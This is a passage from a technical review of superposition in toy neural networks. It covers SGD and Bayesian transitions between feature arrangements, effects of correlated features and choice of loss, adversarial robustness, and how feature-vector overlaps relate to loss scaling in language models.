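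| 2, 3, 4 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.208, 0.160, 0.111 |
| 3, 4, 5, 5 | 2, 1, 0, 1 | 0.153, 0.104, 0.069, 0.062 |

In every step except the last, the network stores one more feature and loses one positive bias. A natural explanation is that gradient descent cannot revive a feature whose output is always zero, so a network that starts with few responsive outputs ends with few stored features, even though a square with four working corners is a much better solution. Transitions were also rare. An appendix shows seven runs with a transition, out of 30 random seeds in the first experiment.

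No run went from a pentagon to a hexagon, although that change would lower the loss by 30 per cent. Chen and colleagues say it may occur with a low probability per SGD step.

Their analysis of the pentagon explains why the step is hard. When the sixth feature has its best positive bias of $1/12$, the Hessian of the loss (its matrix of second derivatives) has one zero eigenvalue, which comes from rotating the whole arrangement, and the rest are positive. This pentagon is therefore a local minimum, where any small change other than a rotation raises the loss.

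Adding a sixth feature to the pentagon with a small vector of length $\varepsilon$ raises the loss, mainly because of interference in the sixth feature's output. In units of $1/18$, the better reconstruction of the feature lowers the loss by $(2 - 3/12)\,\varepsilon^2 = 1.75\,\varepsilon^2$, while the false signals from the five stored features raise it by $3.43\,\varepsilon^2$. When a fifth feature enters a square, the false signals in its output raise the loss by only $2\varepsilon^2$. Interference in the stored outputs adds a little more, but the barrier is still much lower than for the pentagon. This fits the runs, several of which went from the square to the pentagon. The hexagon would become the better arrangement only after the sixth feature had grown well beyond the range of these quadratic terms and the other five had moved aside.

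### The same landscape under Bayesian sampling

Chen and colleagues also studied this loss without gradient descent, using the Bayesian posterior. The posterior is the probability of each choice of parameters after a prior is updated with data. They used a standard Gaussian prior on all weights and biases, and weighted each network by $e^{-N L_N}$, where $N$ is the number of training inputs and $L_N$ is the average loss on them.

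With few inputs, the posterior can favor an arrangement that doesn't have the lowest loss, because the total probability of a region of parameters depends on its volume as well as its loss. Near a critical point, the volume of parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than $\epsilon$ shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. At an ordinary quadratic minimum, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, and each direction in which the loss stays flat lowers $\lambda$ by $1/2$.

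The network has 12 weights and 6 biases, for 18 parameters in total. The hexagon has one flat direction, its rotation, so $\lambda = 17/2 = 8.5$. In the pentagon with a negative bias on the dropped feature, that feature's bias and the two coordinates of its vector can also vary freely, so $\lambda = 14/2 = 7$. If the dropped feature's bias is positive, it must be $1/12$ and the vector must be zero, so $\lambda$ is again 8.5.

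The negative logarithm of a region's total probability, called its free energy, is approximately

$$F \approx N L + \lambda \log N + c,$$

up to a constant shared by all regions, and the region with the lowest $F$ dominates. The pentagon's smaller $\lambda$ gives it an advantage for small $N$, and the hexagon's lower loss wins for large $N$. Setting the two free energies equal gives

$$0.02055\,N = 1.5\log N + 2.75 ,$$

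which holds at $N = 601$. The last number comes from the Gaussian prior, under which the hexagon's longer vectors and larger biases are less probable. Without it, the crossing would come at about 445, so the prediction depends noticeably on a constant that Chen and colleagues say is not well understood.

They tested the prediction with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits regions of parameter space in proportion to their posterior probability. For each number of inputs $N$, they drew ten datasets and ran six chains on each. They classified the samples by how many corners the polygon enclosing the feature vectors had and how many biases were positive. The hexagon became more common than the pentagon between 600 and 700 inputs, close to the predicted 601.

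This agreement holds only if the sampler used the squared error without the factor of one half that appears in the paper's printed likelihood. The loss in the formula has no such factor, and including it in the likelihood would move the predicted crossing to about 1,300.

The free energy also explains why the pentagon with a positive bias on its dropped feature never dominates. It has the same $\lambda$ as the hexagon but a higher loss. It would become more probable than the other pentagon only at about 1,600 inputs, by which point the hexagon already has most of the probability.

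The theory and the samples agree less clearly at either end of the range. Below 400 inputs, many samples lie far from any known critical point, and the classification becomes unreliable. At 4,000 inputs, the sampler gets stuck. Most chains started near the pentagon with the positive bias and rarely left it, and only one reached the hexagon. The share of hexagons mostly depended on how many chains had started at the hexagon. More data deepen the valleys a chain must move between, so random sampling runs into the same barriers as gradient descent.

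Chen and colleagues conjecture that every transition between two arrangements seen in SGD has a corresponding Bayesian transition, in which the posterior shifts between the same two arrangements as $N$ grows. The pentagon and the hexagon are a counterexample to the converse, that every Bayesian transition has a corresponding SGD transition. The exact one-active loss identifies the best arrangement and, with $\lambda$, roughly how much data the posterior needs to favour it, but it does not determine which minimum a training run will reach.

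### How the starting point decides

Even in the smallest network, the result of training depends on the starting weights. With two features, one hidden dimension and zero biases, two weights of the same sign never give the ReLU a negative input, so the network is linear. If both weights also start smaller than $\sqrt2$ in size, gradient descent with small steps never changes their signs and leads to the shared vector $[1/\sqrt2, 1/\sqrt2]$. Weights that start with opposite signs can reach the antipodal pair. At $p = 0.05$, the shared vector's loss is about 19 times that of the antipodal pair, and half of all random starts have equal signs.

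With free biases, the loss to leading order in $p$ still has a suboptimal local minimum, at weights of about 1.06 and 0.43 and a bias of $-0.17$ for the feature with the larger weight. The loss there is 95 per cent of the loss from dropping a feature.

With a second hidden dimension, the two vectors can turn, and their repulsion pushes them apart. More dimensions give vectors more ways to get around each other, which may be why Elhage and colleagues found models with three hidden dimensions much easier to train than models with two.

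Features can also share a direction by chance, even when the network has room to keep them apart. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), studied networks with enough neurons for every feature and still found neurons that responded to several. Random initial weights assign some features to the same neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap. They attribute the overlap to several causes, including regularisation (an added penalty, for example on activity) and noise in the neurons. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes the mechanism as established in stylised settings and also observed in trained models. It adds that a neuron responding to several features is not evidence that the network stores more features than it has dimensions.

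The toy model has no such penalty or noise, and its hidden directions are not tied to individual neurons, but the pair energy suggests why an accidental pairing could last. If two unit vectors start almost opposite each other, with a free dimension to turn into, there is no force between them at order $p$, so they stay where they are on one-active data. The $p^2$ term turns them toward orthogonality, where their loss of $p^2/3$ falls to zero. For small steps of gradient descent, their deviation from exact opposition grows like $e^{2p^2t/3}$, where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. Two nearly coinciding vectors repel each other faster by a factor of $4/p$, which is 80 at $p = 0.05$, so even a weak penalty or a little noise may have time to fix the opposite pairing in place.

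## Correlated features, other losses and larger models

The pair energy was derived for independent features, squared error, tied weights and clean inputs. Independence entered the derivation at only one point, where the chance that all features in a set $B$ are active became $p^{|B|}$. Write $P_B$ for that chance in general. As long as the size of an active value does not depend on which other features are active, the loss is still exactly

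$$L = \sum_B P_B\,\Delta_B .$$

Two unit vectors with overlap $-s$ then cost $P_{ij}(2s^2-s^3)/3$ at second order, where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that both features are active.

We write $\pi = P_{ij}/p$ for the chance that one feature is active given that the other is. It equals $p$ for independent features, 1 for features that always fire together, and 0 for features that never do. The table gives the loss, divided by $p$, for two features that share one hidden dimension, with zero biases.

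| Relation between the features | $\pi$ | Antipodal pair, $\pi/3$ | Shared vector, $1/3-\pi/4$ | One feature dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Independent, $p = 0.05$ | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.321 | 0.333 |
| Together half the time | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.208 | 0.333 |
| Always together | 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.333 |

The shared vector, which stores the sum of the two features, is better than the antipodal pair when $\pi$ exceeds $4/7$. For features that always fire together, an antipodal pair of unit vectors is no better than dropping one feature.

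### Features that fire together or exclude each other

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on feature sets at both extremes of correlation. In their correlated sets, a single random draw determines whether all the features are zero or all are active, and the active values are independent. In their anticorrelated sets, at most one feature is active at a time.

With four features in two dimensions, grouped into two correlated pairs, the networks put the members of each pair at right angles, so each feature was antipodal to a feature from the other pair. The formula gives this arrangement a loss of $2p^2/3$. If the correlated features were antipodal to each other, the loss would be $2p/3$, which is 20 times as large at $p = 0.05$. With two anticorrelated pairs, the networks made the members of each pair antipodal. That arrangement has zero loss at every $p$, because opposite features are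 never active together.

The one-active formula holds exactly, rather than only in the sparse limit, for any single set of mutually exclusive features, such as the inputs Chen and colleagues used.

Correlated features also tended to be orthogonal in larger networks. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden dimensions on two correlated sets of ten features, and each set formed a nearly orthogonal basis. With two sets of three features in three dimensions, training often arranged the features as an octahedron, with features from different sets at opposite corners. Training reached the octahedron by different paths, and on one of them the network first learned a solution like principal component analysis.

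When correlated features can't be orthogonal, Elhage and colleagues found that networks place them side by side, preferring positive interference to negative. For unit-length vectors, the formulas predict the reverse. Two features that always fire together have a loss of $0.167p$ when their vectors are 60 degrees apart and $0.125p$ at 120 degrees, because the ReLU limits the error from negative interference. Optimizing the lengths reverses the order. At 60 degrees, the best squared length is 0.69 and the loss falls to $0.036p$, because interference from each feature makes up for part of the output the other loses when its vector is shortened. At 120 degrees, the best squared length is 1.37 and the loss is $0.083p$.

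This explains why three correlated pairs in two dimensions form a hexagon. With partners side by side and zero biases, the best hexagon has a loss of $p/6$ at leading order. A hexagon of six independent features has a loss of $2p/3$ with zero biases and $0.29p$ with the best biases. The correlated loss is lower partly because the signals from an active pair partly cancel at a silent neighbour, whose overlaps with the nearer and farther members have opposite signs. If the partners were at opposite corners, the loss would be $1.25p$.

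Elhage and colleagues then made the features in this experiment less sparse. No pair merged below $p \approx 0.05$. One pair merged into a single direction between about 0.05 and 0.15, two pairs between 0.15 and 0.2, and all three between 0.25 and 0.5. At higher $p$ the solution matched principal component analysis. The merging must come from inputs in which several pairs are active, because on inputs with one active pair the loss is $p/4$ for three merged pairs and only $p/6$ for the hexagon.

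Correlations also affect which features become neighbours. For independent, equally important features, swapping any two leaves the loss unchanged, so two training runs can reach the same shape with the features in different places. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the angles between class vectors across ten training runs of classifiers. With six classes in two dimensions, the correlation between runs was 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 for inputs correlated in pairs and 0.92 for globally correlated inputs. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the values were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80.

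### Words in real text

Prieto and colleagues tested richer correlations, starting with twelve synthetic features whose correlations follow a circle. Networks with fewer than six hidden dimensions learned the same circular solution as a linear network, while those with six to ten formed antipodal pairs. This switch is consistent with Rankin's limit, which allows at most $2m$ vectors in $m$ dimensions without a positive overlap, so twelve vectors need at least six dimensions.

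Their main experiment used the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, after removing common function words. Each input recorded which of these words occurred in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. A false signal can be useful in this data. The vector for "December" points partly towards the vector for "Christmas", so "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas" when both words occur. The month vectors lie on a circle, and if all the months occur, their signals in the "Christmas" output almost cancel. A linear decoder explained 98 per cent of the variance in the month features, although none of the month vectors were orthogonal.

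Words associated with the Beatles are the clearest counterexample to the one-active picture. The network explained more than half of their variance on held-out text, but almost none when each word was the only active feature. In 81 per cent of the held-out samples containing "Beatles", it reconstructed that word better than when the word appeared alone. The pair energy measures performance only on inputs with one active feature, which for these words are the inputs the network reconstructs worst.

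Both mechanisms occurred in one network with 800 hidden dimensions. Prieto and colleagues classed the 522 most frequent words as linearly recoverable and another 4,073 as recoverable only with the ReLU. Narrow networks and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) favoured the linear solution. Weight decay penalises this solution less because a projection onto $m$ directions requires a total squared length of only $m$, whereas storing $n$ features as unit vectors requires about $n$. In the two-feature case, the total is 2 for the antipodal pair and 1 for the shared vector.

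This experiment changes both the number of active words and the correlations between them, because its inputs are blocks of 20 text records. Prieto and colleagues also say they have no complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates.

### Squared error with a linear output

In an online post, Linda and Phil argue that squared error gives a network no incentive to use superposition. Their experiments used linear networks with no ReLU or biases and with separate encoder and decoder weights. The inputs were binary, with exactly $k$ active features, and every such input was equally likely. They trained networks with three, four and five features in two hidden dimensions at $k = 1$, and with five features at $k = 2$, five times for each of four losses. Squared error produced no consistent arrangement.

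For $k = 1$ they calculated that an equilateral triangle in two dimensions and a tetrahedron in three have exactly the same loss as storing $m$ features and dropping one. They suspected that every encoder that uses all its hidden dimensions ties in this way, but did not prove it. They are right, because the same limit of $n - m$ applies here as in the linear network with tied weights. For any encoder of rank $m$, the best decoder makes the network an orthogonal projection onto $m$ directions, so the squared error summed over the $n$ inputs is exactly $n - m$.

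With the best decoder, the triangle produces an error of size $1/3$ in each of the three outputs for every input, so its total squared error is $1/3$. Dropping a feature produces no error on two inputs and an error of 1 on the third, which also averages $1/3$. The two solutions tie under squared error, but the fourth-power loss is $1/27$ for the triangle and $1/3$ for dropping a feature, because the fourth power penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones with the same total squared error.

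At $k = 2$ the tie breaks, as Linda and Phil expected, because exactly two features are always active together. The best linear network must store the direction in which all features have equal weight. For five features in two dimensions, this reduces the total error to 0.9, from 1.2 for storing two features separately.

None of this conflicts with the toy model, since the limit comes from the linear output. A network whose outputs pass through a ReLU with a bias can perfectly reconstruct five binary features in two dimensions when one is active. The vectors form a regular pentagon with squared length 1.447, and every bias is $-0.447$. The active output is $1.447 - 0.447 = 1$, and the bias exactly cancels the largest signal in an inactive output. The linear network cannot reach a loss below 0.6. The same construction works for any number of binary features in two dimensions, so the post's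 advice to avoid squared error in "any type of toy model of superposition" is too broad. The construction fails for uniformly distributed values because the bias also distorts small active values.

Apparent superposition can also come from unintended mixing of inputs in the training labels. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* examined a model that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. The model's advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it. This result does not bear directly on the pair energy, because the model had to compute functions of its features, not merely store them.

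### Other losses and separate decoder weights

The repulsion between feature vectors depends on the loss. Linda and Phil found that a fourth-power loss repelled vectors from each other's opposites as strongly as from each other, as expected for a linear network with an even power. Binary cross-entropy, which treats each output as a separate yes-or-no prediction, spread three features well but stored only two when there were four or five. Ordinary cross-entropy, which treats the outputs as alternatives with one correct answer, gave what they considered the clearest superposition, though it applies only when one feature is active.

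A calculation with tied weights suggests why cross-entropy does well. If all feature vectors have length $\kappa$, and the hidden vector is the active feature's vector scaled to length 1, the loss for feature $i$ is

$$\ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j\ne i} e^{-\kappa(1-\cos\theta_{ij})}\Big).$$

When the loss is small, this is approximately the sum. Since $1-\cos\theta = \rho^2/2$, where $\rho$ is the distance between two points on the unit sphere, each pair contributes $e^{-\kappa\rho^2/2}$. This energy is repulsive at every distance, with no flat region beyond 90 degrees, and the theorem of Cohn and Kumar covers it. Cross-entropy is therefore a closer analogue of Thomson's problem than the ReLU model is, and three features in a plane form an equilateral triangle even without higher-order terms.

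At the other extreme, a loss can remove the pair energy, as in the linear network mentioned near the start, where the loss counted only the error in one target output. One-active inputs then contribute only the error in reconstructing the active feature, which is zero for any number of unit vectors. If the unit vectors all differ, the active feature still has the largest output, so one can identify it. But the network no longer has to keep the other outputs at zero, which is the difficult part of the original task.

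Tied weights matter more than they seem to. With tied weights and zero biases, at most $2m$ features can avoid interference on one-active inputs, which is six in three dimensions. With separate decoder weights, three dimensions are enough for any number. Place $n$ features at equally spaced angles $\theta_i$ and set

$$E_i = (\cos\theta_i,\ \sin\theta_i,\ 1), \qquad D_j = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}(\cos\theta_j,\ \sin\theta_j,\ -\gamma), \qquad \gamma = \cos\frac{2\pi}{n},$$

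where $E_i$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$ and $D_j$ the decoder vector of output $j$. If feature $i$ alone is active with value $x$, output $i$ receives exactly $x$, and every other output receives zero or less.

When several features are active, the silent outputs still receive no positive signal, and the error on each active output is at most the feature's own value. The total loss is therefore at most $n(n-1)p^2/3$. For twelve features at $p = 0.01$ this is 0.0044, while storing six features as an octahedron and dropping the other six gives a loss of about 0.02. The decoder vectors grow roughly in proportion to $n^2$, so training, especially with weight decay, may not find this solution. Its existence still shows that Rankin's limit, and the geometry that follows from it, depend on using the same vectors to write and read features.

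### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has changed slightly in order to cause a large error. In the toy model, a change of length $\varepsilon$ to the input can move output $i$ by at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j a_{ij}^2} = \varepsilon\, l_i/\sqrt{D_i},$$

where the sum includes $a_{ii} = l_i$, and $D_i$ here is the feature dimensionality. For a feature of length 1, the worst squared change is thus proportional to $1/D_i$, the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues found this relationship in trained networks. They limited the attacks to a tenth of the average input length, and vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, closely following the number of features per dimension.

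In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained networks with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions on an equal mix of clean and adversarial inputs. He treats positive overlaps as the harmful ones, consistent with the pair energy. The adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels he tested. He also scaled the feature vectors to length 1 and summed each feature's overlaps with all the others. The sums were close to $-1$ for kept features and higher for dropped ones. He interprets $-1$ as a sign of antipodal pairs.

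However, the sum equals $-1$ whenever the unit vectors in a group add up to zero, so it cannot distinguish antipodal pairs from triangles or pentagons. The sums for dropped features are even harder to interpret, because their vectors have lengths below 0.01 and scaling them to length 1 magnifies whatever small component remains. The setting is also far from the sparse limit, with 10 to 22 active features per input.

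The theory gives another reason to think that negative overlaps also matter under attack. If an attacker can push a silent feature below zero, which never happens in clean data, the feature's negative overlaps produce positive signals. The bound above therefore includes squared overlaps of either sign, as the loss of a linear network does, and the worst squared change is twice as large for an antipodal pair as for an orthogonal feature.

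In a second experiment, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, whereas ordinary training kept all of them at the two sparsest levels. Overlaps are hardly needed to explain this result, because dropping a weak feature adds only $1/900$ as much loss as dropping a strong one. At $p = 0.1$, the attacks also had a length of about 1, roughly five times the value of an active weak feature. Elimadi describes his theoretical argument as conceptual and notes that his evidence is confined to the toy model.

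### Overlaps and loss in language models

The main evidence from large networks is how their loss falls with width. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* first reports results for toy models with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 hidden dimensions ($m$), trained with a modified weight decay that pushed every feature vector towards length 1. For three distributions of feature frequency, the loss fell as $m^{-1.01}$, $m^{-1.0}$ and $m^{-0.89}$. In smaller models, the mean squared overlap between the longer feature vectors was close to $1/m$. For very uneven frequencies, the loss fell faster than $1/m$.

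The paper then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the largest with about 70 billion parameters. It treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and took its vector from the output matrix, which turns the last hidden vector into a score for every token. The mean squared overlap of these vectors roughly followed $1/m$, but the data were noisy and the paper did not fit a line to them. The loss on four text collections fitted

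$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha}} + L_0, \qquad \alpha = 0.91 \pm 0.04,$$

with a common $C$ and $\alpha$ and a separate constant $L_0$ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The published scaling results for the Chinchilla models imply an exponent of $0.88 \pm 0.06$.

Language models minimise cross-entropy, so the paper expands that loss for small overlaps. The terms linear in the overlaps contribute a small constant that depends on the data, and the leading width-dependent term is proportional to the sum of squared overlaps. The expansion requires $n e^{-\kappa}$ to be small, so for 50,000 tokens the vectors need a length $\kappa$ above about 11. It also requires $\kappa\cos\theta$ to be much less than 1. At that length, with typical cosines of $1/\sqrt m$, this product is about 0.34 at a width of 1,000 and 1.1 at a width of 100, so the approximation is reasonable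 only for wide models.

These results support an average account of interference, not the detailed pairwise one. The sum of squared overlaps over pairs is the frame potential, which is the same for every tight frame. Random directions also have a mean squared overlap of $1/m$, close to the lowest possible average. Measuring $1/m$ therefore shows that the token vectors are spread fairly evenly, but not which tokens are neighbours or whether their overlaps are mostly negative. The ReLU's pair energy depends on the sign of the overlap, which the measurements discard.

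For well-spread vectors, the one-active loss with a bias threshold and the Gaussian approximation for many active features both fall as $1/m$, so the exponent does not distinguish between them either. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that the measurements support one interpretation of the output matrix but "do not identify the mechanism of loss scaling throughout the network". Because wider models are usually deeper too, *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, separates the effects by fitting the Pythia losses with terms for training time, width and depth. It finds the data consistent with a $1/m$ term, but its estimate of the width term depends on first subtracting the fitted depth term and a constant.

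Varying the number of active features distinguishes the explanations better. One-active errors grow in proportion to that number, while Gaussian interference in a network that stores every feature grows roughly with its square. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* found roughly linear growth with 1,000 features as the average number of active features rose from 1 to about 7.5. *Emergent phases of superposition* used 10,000 features and found approximately quadratic growth in networks wide enough to store them all, but linear growth in narrower networks that dropped most of them. The two studies also used different feature frequencies and training penalties, so their different results do not by themselves show which explanation is right. In a language model, researchers can choose the width but not the number of active features, which is unknown.
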